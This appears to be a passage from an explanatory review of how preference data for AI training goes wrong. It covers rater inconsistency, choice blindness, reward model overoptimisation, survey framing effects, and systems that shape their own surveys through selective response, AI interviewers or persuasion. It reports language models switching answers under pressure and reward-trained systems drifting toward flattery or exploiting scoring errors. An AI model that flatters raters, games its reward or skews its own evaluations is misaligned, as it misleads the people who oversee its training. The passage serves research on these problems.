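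Methods that correct for random noise may also fail when label flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels by reply length, so that the data favoured short replies. When it flipped 20% or more of the labels, a training method designed to handle noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation, which does not correct for noise.

### Secretly swapped choices

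Wu also tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answers. Psychologists call failing to notice such a change *choice blindness*. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. People noticed only 13% of the time.

In Wu's version, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked why it was better. For four of each person's choices, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." People reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One person had chosen a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page showed them the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and they praised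 its "specific and accurate information".

However, people's explanations suggest that many hadn't adopted the swapped choice. In 34.5% of cases they described the reply they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and hardly read the new page. They described the swapped reply in 21% of cases, and in 35.5% their explanation was too vague to match to either. Nine people who never reported a swap at the time described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The sample was also small, and all 18 reports came from 11 people, so the true rate is less certain than it would be with 200 independent tests.

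The experiment is better evidence about a common safeguard, asking raters to explain their choices, than about natural instability. The explanations for undetected swaps were as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't have used length or timing to tell them apart. The experiment doesn't show how many people would have chosen differently if Wu had asked them again, and an ordinary rating website saves the original click.

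Wu gave fifteen language models a similar test by calmly telling them that they had chosen the other reply. Nine of them almost never accepted this, but the models' earlier explanations were still in the context. When Wu had them state only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Many models also changed their answer when the experimenter reported it correctly but said that the other reply was much better. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of switching was 91%.

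### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues had found that people gave very different scores to the same chatbot reply. They examined how dropping the least consistent raters, which a developer might do to stabilise the target, would affect judgements of harm.

They first measured how often people were inconsistent. In PRISM, they compared scores that the same person had given to very similar items, and in 136 of 683 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In about half of those 136 cases, though, the replies weren't identical, so a different score could be reasonable.

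Ghafouri and colleagues' other dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. In the three pairs they judged to be the same request in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different technical language. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the other. These figures depend on one researcher's reading of seven pairs.

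To decide whom to drop, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set}}$$

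A low value means that someone gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which doesn't necessarily make them a better judge. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at eleven levels of harm, so a theme can include both a mild question and a dangerous request. A careful rater would score those far apart, which this measure would count as inconsistency.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average than those of the other half. Dropping them would make the panel stricter, raising its average rating by about half that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues incorrectly give the full 13.2 points as the effect of this filtering.

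They then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and recording whether the majority rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix shows that using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%. The share would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a small shift can change the majority.

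Whether removing the less consistent raters corrects the target depends on why they are more lenient. If they read carelessly and miss the dangerous part of a request, dropping them brings the target closer to what attentive people think. If they judge each request on its details while others react to the theme, dropping them replaces one view of harm with another. The data fit both explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal characteristics hardly predicted inconsistency, so dropping these raters could change the panel's opinions while leaving it demographically balanced.

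A developer could check whether erratic raters' leniency is an opinion or noise by asking them to rate the same prompts again. Averaging each person's answers would reduce the noise without losing that person's view. If the averages were still lenient, removing these raters would remove an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters produces a better reward model.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

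A reward model's score for a reply combines the reply's real value with some error. Picking the highest score therefore favours both good replies and replies that the model overrates. Suppose value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 64 replies will score about 3.3 points above average, but only about 1.7 of those points will be real value, and the rest will be error.

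In that case, searching through more replies still helps, though quality improves less than the scores do. Searching becomes harmful when a few scoring errors are much larger than the real differences between replies. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a phrase that makes it worse but earns it a huge score. As in the bullet-point example, the chance of picking such a reply grows with the search, from 0.4% with 4 candidates to more than 99% with 5,000. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the language model to produce the phrase more often.

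Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against the trained models, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

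$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance it is gone, and beyond that the language model is worse than before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods like direct preference optimisation, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

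Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain from training on $M$ comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of replies, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a typical prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. More data helps only slowly. If every reply is relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by about 40%. The limit has the same form whether or not people's choices include random noise, and experiments with a large reward model in place of people closely matched the predicted growth.

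This analysis assumes that noise doesn't consistently favour any type of reply, so it doesn't cover biases caused by the wording of the question.

A developer can't tell from a reward model's own scores that unstable answers have made it worse. Wu used the models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels were flipped, the less the picks improved on a random reply, and with half flipped they were no better. Yet every model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The comparison favours the original labels because the model trained on them also scored the picks, but this doesn't affect the rise in each model's own scores.

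The results on noise tolerance come mostly from tests on ordinary pairs of replies, and a reward model can do well on those while badly overrating a few unusual replies. These replies hardly affect its average accuracy, but optimising against the reward model pushes the trained model towards them. Developers can expose some of these errors by collecting new comparisons on the replies that the optimised model produces.

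## Choosing a target when answers conflict

Careful data collection can remove many careless answers, but a developer must still decide what to do when two fair versions of a survey give opposite results. Around 1950, interviewers asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When this question came first, 36% agreed, compared with 73% when it followed a question about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, begins *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* with this poll and asks what such people's true values are.

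A system built to follow public opinion would keep the journalists out or let them in depending on which question order was used in the poll it learned from, and both orders are reasonable.

### Estimating a preference behind the answers

One response is that people do have a preference about the journalists, but question order hides it in some of them. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) assume that people who would give the same answer in either order are reporting what they want. A researcher can work out how many such people there are, but not who they are, because each person answered in only one order.

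Suppose the question about American journalists makes some people more willing to admit communist ones and makes nobody less willing. Anyone who agreed when the communist question came first would then have agreed in the other order too, so 36% always say yes. Anyone who refused even after the question about Americans would always refuse, which gives 27% (counting everyone who didn't agree as a refusal). The other 37% answer according to the order. Among the 63% whom the order doesn't move, the share in favour is

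$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.27} \approx 57\%$$

Randomising the order and pooling the answers would have given 54.5% instead. The random order would have split the 37% evenly between yes and no, pulling the total towards 50%. Goldin and Reck show in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018) that pooling, the conventional approach, generally doesn't estimate anything useful.

The calculation requires random assignment to the two question orders, which a researcher can arrange, but its other assumptions are harder to guarantee. For example, thinking about American journalists in Moscow might remind some people of Soviet censorship and make them less willing to let communists in. If so, the true share in favor among people whose answers don't depend on the order is higher than 57%, and could in principle be as high as 100%.

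People may also give the same answer in both orders because of a bias that both versions share. If the word "communist" put some people off in both versions, their consistent refusals would count as preferences. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can correct only for influences that differ between the versions a researcher has tried.

The method also assumes that question order has no bearing on what people want. Goldin and Reck give the season as an example of something that does, so choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't a framing effect. Question order may be relevant too. After the question about American journalists, some people may have taken the next one to be about a mutual arrangement, while people who heard that question first may have taken it to be about a one-sided concession. Someone can consistently favour a mutual arrangement and oppose a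 one-sided concession.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) argue in *Constructive Decision Theory* that many framing effects come from a mismatch of this kind between the researcher's description of a decision and the respondent's. In their model, people choose between instructions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B", and each person has their own view of which statements are equivalent. A respondent can therefore answer differently under two descriptions that the researcher considers equivalent and still be rational by their own understanding. Where this explains a shift in answers, there is no single preference to estimate, and the developer has to decide whether the system will carry out an exchange or a concession.

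### Extending the estimate to everyone else

The 57% describes only the people whom the order doesn't move. What it implies about the whole public depends on what a researcher is willing to assume about the rest:

| Assumption | In favour, among people the order doesn't move | In favour, whole public |
|---|---|---|
| The order may move people in either direction | 57% to 100% | 9% to 100% |
| The order moves people in one direction only | 57% | 36% to 73% |
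| As above, and the people it moves want the same things as everyone else | 57% | 57% |

Under the middle assumption, admission has majority support if more than about 38% of the movable people really favour it. Their answers can't show whether they do, because the order determines those answers.

Goldin and Reck faced the same gap in real data on a company pension. When new employees had to sign up, 49% joined. After the company began enrolling people automatically unless they opted out, 86% did. About 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 78% of those preferred to join. For the remaining employees, the estimate depended on the model. It was 71% if they wanted the same as colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race whose choice didn't depend on the default. It was 56% if people instead stick with the default when they have little to gain by leaving it.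 Goldin and Reck could show that employees' preferences and their sensitivity to the default were related, but not which model was right.

Similarly, in surveys, people with strong views on press freedom are presumably harder to sway, so they may be overrepresented among those who don't change their answers. The kidney studies found that answers were least stable when the choice was close, which also suggests that people who change their answers differ from the rest in how much they care.

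Goldin and Reck suggest learning more about the people who can be swayed by changing how easily people are swayed, for example by varying the time pressure. In an invented example, giving people an extra minute narrows the two results to 42% and 65%. The unmoved group grows from 63% of the public to 77%, and the share who always say yes grows from 36% to 42%. People in favour therefore make up 6 of the additional 14 percentage points, or 43%, compared with 57% of those who were unmoved from the start. A researcher might infer that the people who can still be swayed also lean against admission.

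This inference holds only if the extra minute affects how easily the order sways people, not what they want. That seems plausible for a pension, where an employee with more time can work out what the plan is worth. It is doubtful for a preference that people construct while answering, because the extra minute may help produce it.

### Keeping only what survives every version

A more cautious approach makes no guess about the people who change their answers. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that option $x$ is better than option $y$ for a person only when

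$$x\,P^*\,y: \quad \text{the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

"Never" covers every set of options and every way of presenting them that the analyst counts as relevant. Bernheim says this defines welfare directly in terms of choice, with no claim about the well-being or objectives behind the choices.

Admitting the journalists is better than excluding them for someone who supports admission in both question orders, and worse for someone who opposes it in both. Neither policy is better for someone whose answer depends on the order. If the order moves people in only one direction, the relation ranks the two policies for 63% of the public and leaves them unranked for 37%. Among those with a ranking, 57% favour admission, the same share as in Goldin and Reck's calculation, but the two approaches differ on the other 37% of the public.

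The relation never ranks a person's choice below another option that was available, and of all the rankings with that property, it ranks the most pairs. It also can't be circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. If it were, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because the relation ranks one option below another only if the person never chooses it when the other is available.

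It can also resolve some conflicts between surveys completely. For example, Bigman and Gray's two surveys about self-driving cars offered different options. Someone who would save women when forced to choose, but would treat men and women equally when allowed to, ranks equal treatment first, favouring women second and favouring men last. This conclusion depends on ignoring the difference between choosing the outcome of one accident and choosing a rule for all cars.

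Where the options stay the same and only their presentation changes, the relation often ranks very little. Testing another version of a survey can remove rankings but never add any, so more thorough testing leaves a developer with fewer preferences. A single odd version can undo a ranking that held in a hundred others. Suppose a third version of the journalist poll described the visitors as "Soviet" instead of "communist", and some of the people who had always refused now agreed. Those people would join the unranked group.

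Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion is "not universally discerning" and allow analysts to refine it by discounting some choices. For instance, an analyst might ignore answers from people who misread the question. It is much less clear which order of the journalist questions to ignore, and Goldin and Reck see little reason in general to think that any one order reveals what everyone really prefers.

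A system may still have to act on an unranked pair. A reward model has to score both options, but giving them the same score would wrongly treat them as tied. If someone were truly indifferent about admitting the journalists, a small extra benefit, such as slightly better foreign news, would decide the matter. Someone torn between press freedom and national security might keep changing their answer with the order of the questions, even with the extra benefit. In such cases the system could keep the existing policy or ask the person to decide, though their answer may depend on how the question is worded.

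### Values that nobody has settled

Goldin and Reck look for a preference that the survey failed to record among the 37% of respondents whose answers depended on question order. Armstrong doubts that there is one. He supposes that a few Americans had firm views on press freedom or national security, while most had milder versions of both, and the first question made one of the two more prominent. He calls such values underdetermined. Asking what these people really wanted is, he says, like asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup, given that a handball helped it win.

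One reader replied that Argentina plainly did win, since the win is in the record books. But the record settles the matter only because football has rules about whose decision stands. Nobody has adopted such a rule for survey answers, and Armstrong thinks developers will have to choose one.

The poll only partly supports his view. If the question order moved people in only one direction, it moved 37% of them, a large minority. Others may have held equally mild views that happened not to change with this pair of questions, but we can't tell from the figures how many.

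Unsettled values are also hard to distinguish from hidden ones. Suppose a researcher showed some of the 37% both questions, pointed out that their answers depended on the order, and asked them to decide. Many would probably pick an answer and stand by it. They might have discovered what they wanted all along, or they might have made up their minds on the spot. The best evidence for Armstrong's view would be that their final answers depended on how the researcher explained the problem.

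Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks inconsistent people lack a preference worth counting can use only the figure for consistent people. Relying on that figure alone is still a decision about whose views matter.

According to Armstrong, turning people's values into something precise enough for a machine "is not value-free". A developer could resolve the journalist question by following the answers people give when thinking about security, following those they give when thinking about fairness, or choosing a position between them. Each choice favours one of the values in dispute. Armstrong illustrates this by asking whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, and he responds by asking whether you want it to. People will probably be sober when they decide.

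### Questions that nobody has asked yet

Armstrong still considers answers useful. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he proposes describing a person's values by the judgements they would make after various short prompts, such as a question, an email or something on television, because people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing an essay isn't thinking about their politics or taste in music, but could say something about either if a friend asked.

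In slightly simplified form, each prompt $h$ at time $t$ leads the person to compare two situations, $s$ and $s'$, and produces a judgement

$$h \mapsto J_{h,t}(s, s')$$

The sign of $J$ shows which situation the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Nobody could test all these prompts, so the AI system would have to estimate the judgements. The prompts can include unfamiliar questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

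Armstrong expects the judgements to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, more often for unfamiliar questions than for ordinary ones. One person might think of the Neanderthals as a people after one prompt and as an endangered species after another. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, he answered that they do a bit of both. He regards the pattern of contradictions as information. For the journalist poll, a system would record that a person says yes when thinking about fairness between countries and no otherwise, which is more informative than either answer alone.

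The record still doesn't show which policy to adopt, and it depends on which prompts the system considers. Armstrong limits these to short prompts that are the first a person receives in a given period, such as a week, because a longer series would give the AI more power to change people's values instead of reflecting them. These limits make sense, but they favour first reactions over considered views, since they rule out the long conversation someone might need to work out what they think about Neanderthals.

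### Replacing answers with axioms

If observed answers are this unreliable, a developer could do without them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as adjusting a model's parameters $\theta$ while taking account of a distance

$$\lVert f(\theta) - g(\omega) \rVert$$

between the model and a target $\omega$. They call alignment *empirical* if the target consists of observed human behaviour and *prescriptive* if it comes from axioms laid down in advance. They oppose building observed behaviour into a model before release and prefer axioms, although they approve of using observations to explain or adjust a model afterwards.

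Rodemann and colleagues make the familiar point that larger samples don't remove systematic survey errors, in which they include sampling the wrong population and missing people who refuse to take part. They also argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them, so a system should learn from the principles.

In PRISM, people's stated priorities differ from their preferences in conversation, but this difference doesn't show which of the two is the better guide.

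Axioms would give limited help with the journalists. One natural axiom is that the verdict must not depend on the order of the questions. This rules out adopting whatever result the poll gives under each order, but "always admit them" and "always exclude them" both satisfy it. Another is that each country should treat the other's journalists as it wants its own treated, which leaves openness on both sides or on neither. Many respondents would have rejected this second axiom. When the communist question came first, 66% wanted American journalists to be free to report from the Soviet Union, and at least 30% of respondents wanted that freedom for their own side but wouldn't grant it to the other. In the reverse order, 90% wanted it for American journalists and 73% would grant it to communist ones, so at least 17% wanted it only for their own side.

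To get a verdict, a developer needs a more substantive axiom, such as "journalists may report from anywhere", but whether to accept that axiom is more or less the question in dispute. Someone has to choose between it and an axiom that puts national security first. If the developer asks the public, as Anthropic did for its list of principles, it is running another survey.

Axioms do have the advantage that anyone can read them and object to them, whereas the effect of question order on a reward model is hard to find even for someone looking for it.

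### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about an issue may still agree on how to settle it, for instance by voting or debate. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans to see whether this holds for moral questions. People disagreed strongly about issues such as abortion but generally supported letting society decide through a process of reflection such as democracy. The researchers suggest that AI systems should aim for what such a process would conclude rather than for any one group's current beliefs.

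Support for a procedure is also a survey result, so it could be just as unstable. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested this in a follow-up. Support changed little when they reversed the answer scale or asked how good the outcome would be instead of whether people agreed with the procedure. It fell when they mentioned that the procedure would reach a conclusion opposite to the respondent's own view on abortion, or that the people deciding would have different moral or political views. It also fell after a reminder that people have flaws.

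The largest problem for an AI developer was that people gave much less support when very intelligent and benevolent AIs would make the decision than when equally intelligent and benevolent humans would. Yet the same group later surveyed 1,000 Americans about what values should go into AI assistants, government advisers and robots, and concluded that people may be open to AIs that follow reflection procedures. *Aligned with who* summarises this later survey. Whether the public accepts this approach may therefore depend on whether a survey describes the AI as deciding or as following a procedure.

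Not all of these shifts are framing effects, since learning that a vote will go against you is new information, and it isn't irrational to judge a procedure partly by its results. But a procedure is useful for settling disputes only if people accept it when they lose. Someone who would accept a citizens' debate about the communist journalists only if it keeps them out hasn't agreed to let the debate decide.

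Asking about procedures instead of issues can still help if answers about procedures are more stable, as the rewording test suggests they might be. But the test covered only a few wordings, and a procedure also has details to settle, including who takes part and what question they debate.

### What the answers are for

Which approach makes sense depends partly on why the developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's replies. They can extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about something, or have the authority to decide. An unstable answer means something different in each role.

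OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project used raters to stand in for its designers. The designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If raters applying a company policy on foreign journalists gave 36% approval with the questions in one order and 73% in the other, the policy would be unclear. The designers could look at the conflicting cases, say which answer they meant and overrule the rest. This works only if the designers know what they want, and their own answers may also depend on the order.

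Raters who judge whether a medical dose is correct provide evidence about a fact. Instability in their answers is error, which developers can reduce by choosing raters with more expertise or combining more answers. Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage who say yes to questions like this, because disagreement between people is part of what the developer wants to know. If one person's answer changes with the order, that is still a measurement problem. Goldin and Reck's method works well for measuring community opinion, and so does reporting that support for admitting the journalists lies between 36% and 73%.

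Raters with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose decisions count because of who its members are, whether or not the decisions are correct. If such a group would vote to exclude the journalists under one question order and admit them under the other, whoever set the order made the decision, and better estimation doesn't solve this.

Goldin and Reck point out that randomising the wording of a referendum pushes the result towards 50%, which matters if the measure needs more than a simple majority. They suggest that it may then be best to count only the consistent voters. Suppose admitting the journalists required 55%. The pooled vote of 54.5% would fail, while the consistent voters' 57% would pass. The 57% figure is the better estimate of settled opinion, but using it to decide the referendum ignores 37% of the electorate because the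 order of two questions could sway them. It would be fairer to agree on the questions before anyone knows the result, or to let voters see both and discuss them before voting.

Coyne thinks either the designers or a representative group could properly decide questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the answer. He favours the group for political controversies and the designers for matters of style, such as how excited a chatbot should sound. He therefore recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately, with raters, instructions and checks suited to each, instead of asking everyone which reply is better overall.

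Instructions to raters rarely make clear whose standards they should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree. The same ambiguity could make even a rater with stable preferences give inconsistent answers, if they judge one reply as they think the company would and the next by their own standards.

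Coyne also warns that a company can claim its raters had authority while keeping control of the process, which shifts responsibility for the results onto people who never really decided. Question order would make this easy. A company that wanted to admit the journalists could ask about American ones first, then announce that 73% of the public had made the decision.

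## How a guided system can affect its own survey

An AI system trained on people's survey answers can also affect the survey itself, often without anyone planning it, because people answer after using the system or while looking at its output. The system may influence who gets the questionnaire, which questions it contains, what respondents already think, who or what fills it in, and what pleases people while they rate.

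Some of these influences are side effects that would occur even if they did nothing for the system's score. A recommender that shows a video mostly to football fans will mostly collect football fans' opinions of it. Other influences raise the score, so training strengthens them. A chatbot becomes more flattering if raters reward flattery, even if it has no internal model of the raters or the survey. Sometimes a person, or conceivably an AI system, deliberately influences the survey to get a particular result.

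The remedy depends on how the influence arises. A developer can often measure a side effect and correct for it. An influence that training rewards tends to come back in another form after a correction, and someone who manipulates a survey on purpose will look for ways around the checks.

### Who gets the questionnaire, and when

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the short-video app Kuaishou trains on viewers' satisfaction. A small form at the bottom of the screen reads "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The app shows the form on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those forms get a response, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

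Survey answers train one part of the ranking model to predict which videos people will call satisfying. The main part learns mostly from behaviour, such as watch time and likes, and a version of direct preference optimisation moves its rankings towards the satisfaction predictions. Both parts update continuously, so survey answers influence which videos the app later shows and to whom. Because only people who see a video can answer a question about it, earlier answers also affect who can answer later questions.

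The form appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues reasonably chose this rule so that people would watch enough of a video to judge it. However, the rule excludes anyone who swipes away sooner. Suppose 1,000 people start each of two videos, and each video would satisfy 400 of them. The first has an off-putting opening, and 500 of the 600 unhappy viewers leave before the form can appear. The second disappoints viewers later, so everyone stays long enough for the form to appear. If the remaining viewers are all equally likely to answer, 80% of respondents will call the first video satisfying, compared with 40% for the second.

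A model trained on these answers would rank the first video higher. Showing it to more people wouldn't correct the mistake, because new viewers who dislike it would also leave early. The behavioural data partly offset this, since quick exits reduce watch time.

The usual way to correct for uneven response is to give more weight to answers that the survey was less likely to obtain. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability of getting an answer from that viewer. The corrected share of satisfied viewers is

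$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

This method is called inverse propensity weighting. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that applies it to questionnaires. In the invented example below, an app shows 10,000 forms to heavy users and 10,000 to casual users.

| | Heavy users | Casual users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually satisfied | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Chance of answering | 3% | 1% | 2% |
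| Answers received | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Satisfied answers | 240 | 50 | 290 |

The raw answers give a satisfaction rate of 72.5%, which is too high because heavy users answer more often. Weighting each heavy user's answer by about 33 and each casual user's answer by 100 gives the correct rate of 65%.

However, the weights can use only what the app knows about its viewers. Suppose that dissatisfied casual users answer 1.5% of the time and satisfied ones only 0.5%. The app still receives 100 answers from casual users, but only 25 are positive, and the same weights now give 52.5%. The app cannot detect the error from these data, because a group in which 25% were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to answer would produce the same results.

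Weighting also can't represent people who had no chance of answering, such as those who left within the first few seconds. If someone with a 0.01% chance of answering does respond, their answer counts as much as those of 300 heavy users, so one careless tap can move the result. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the original bias. The probabilities of answering also change whenever the ranking model does, and Kuaishou's model changes constantly.

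Li and colleagues tested their method for seven days on about 5% of the app's traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, depending on the part of the app, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% to 1.1%. People may well have liked the videos more, but a change in who answered could also produce figures this small. If 70% of answers had been positive before the test, an increase of about 3% in satisfied viewers' response rate, for instance from 1.50% to 1.55%, would raise that share by 0.9%.

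The researchers also found that people who tapped "Satisfied" watched and liked more than usual, while people who tapped "Dissatisfied" did less of both. This is good evidence that the answers are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the majority who didn't answer would have responded the same way.

An app could learn more about that majority by paying a random sample of viewers to answer, including some who had swiped away. It could also show some people randomly chosen videos, so that the ranking model doesn't select every video people judge. Kuaishou's form measures how people feel while watching, as its designers intended, but someone who enjoys each video may still regret spending the evening that way. Sending some forms the next day would show how often that happens.

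### What the interviewer asks

Language models now conduct interviews about AI. Anthropic (2025) describes Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses the company's model, Claude. Claude drafts questions based on the researchers' goals and hypotheses, and the researchers edit them. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapts its follow-up questions to their answers, and helps analyse the transcripts. In the first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. Anthropic expects such interviews to help improve Claude's character and training, so Claude has some influence over the evidence that will shape later versions of itself.

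Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows how much a follow-up question can affect survey answers. In December 2025, the company invited Claude users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what achieving this would make possible, they talked about cooking with their mother or having time to read. Anthropic concluded that most of the wishes were about living better, not just working faster.

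The follow-up may have uncovered people's real reasons. But asking for a purpose beyond the first answer leads people away from work, and some may have thought of a purpose only because Claude asked for one. An interviewer who asked which tasks they most wanted to speed up would presumably have heard more about work. Claude also decided how to classify the answers, giving each person a single main wish. It put 18.8% of people under "professional excellence" and 11.1% under "time freedom", although someone who wants to automate their email to get home earlier could belong in either group.

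The interviews asked about hopes before concerns, and the participants were active users who had found Claude worth continuing to use. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have made the answers more positive and encouraged people to describe a downside of whatever they had just hoped for. It argues that the interview's structure can't fully explain the results, because people who mentioned a benefit were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely to mention the matching harm, depending on the subject. Anthropic says a structural effect should have been about the same for every subject. This is some evidence, but order effects can differ widely between subjects, as Gallup's polls show.

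Recruiting existing users also lets the system affect who is surveyed. People who disliked Claude enough to stop using it were not surveyed, so a product's results can improve when it drives dissatisfied users away.

Researchers have mostly asked whether AI interviewers do as well as people. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites work in which language models got answers comparable to those from human-led interviews at much lower cost. The interviewer's form can still affect how people respond. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), which reviews AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that people round numbers more often when speaking than when typing. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites research on older automated phone systems, in which people gave different answers than they gave human interviewers and 24% ended the call early, compared with 2% for human interviewers.

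These comparisons don't show whether Claude and a competitor's model would get different answers about Claude. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its first test: people who know they are talking to an AI about AI may answer differently than they would to a person. The concern is greater for its next planned study, in which the same tool will ask users whether Claude is making their lives better, because users may find it awkward to tell an interviewer that it is bad for them.

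A company could test whether the choice of interviewer affects people's answers by randomly assigning them to AI interviewers that use different companies' models but the same list of questions, or to human interviewers. With 2,000 people per group, the test would probably detect differences of 4 or 5 percentage points, and 2,000 is a small fraction of the interviews Anthropic has already run. The company could also compare interview answers with usage records. In Anthropic's first test of its AI interviewer, 65% of participants said they mainly worked alongside AI rather than having it do tasks for them, but Anthropic classified only 47% of tasks in Claude conversations that way. The two samples differed, so the gap isn't necessarily due to bias in the interviews, but it is a reason not to rely on interviews alone.

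A company could also ask interviewees to approve a summary of what they said. This would catch only some of the mistakes, since most of Wu's raters did not notice when someone swapped their choices.

Anthropic says the interviews "help shape how we build Claude", and its researchers review the questions and interpret the results. Nothing in its account suggests that training rewards Claude for favourable interviews, but that could change unintentionally. If a company had two versions of a model interview their own users and released the one whose users reported greater wellbeing, it would be selecting partly for skill at drawing out cheerful answers. Using the same separate interviewer for both versions would avoid this.

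### What respondents think beforehand

A system can also change the opinions that a survey later measures. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader and answered the question again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

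In the first two studies, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 points more for elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

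A conversation's persuasiveness depended more on how many factual claims it contained than on how many were true. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, and their sense that the other side had made things up hardly correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

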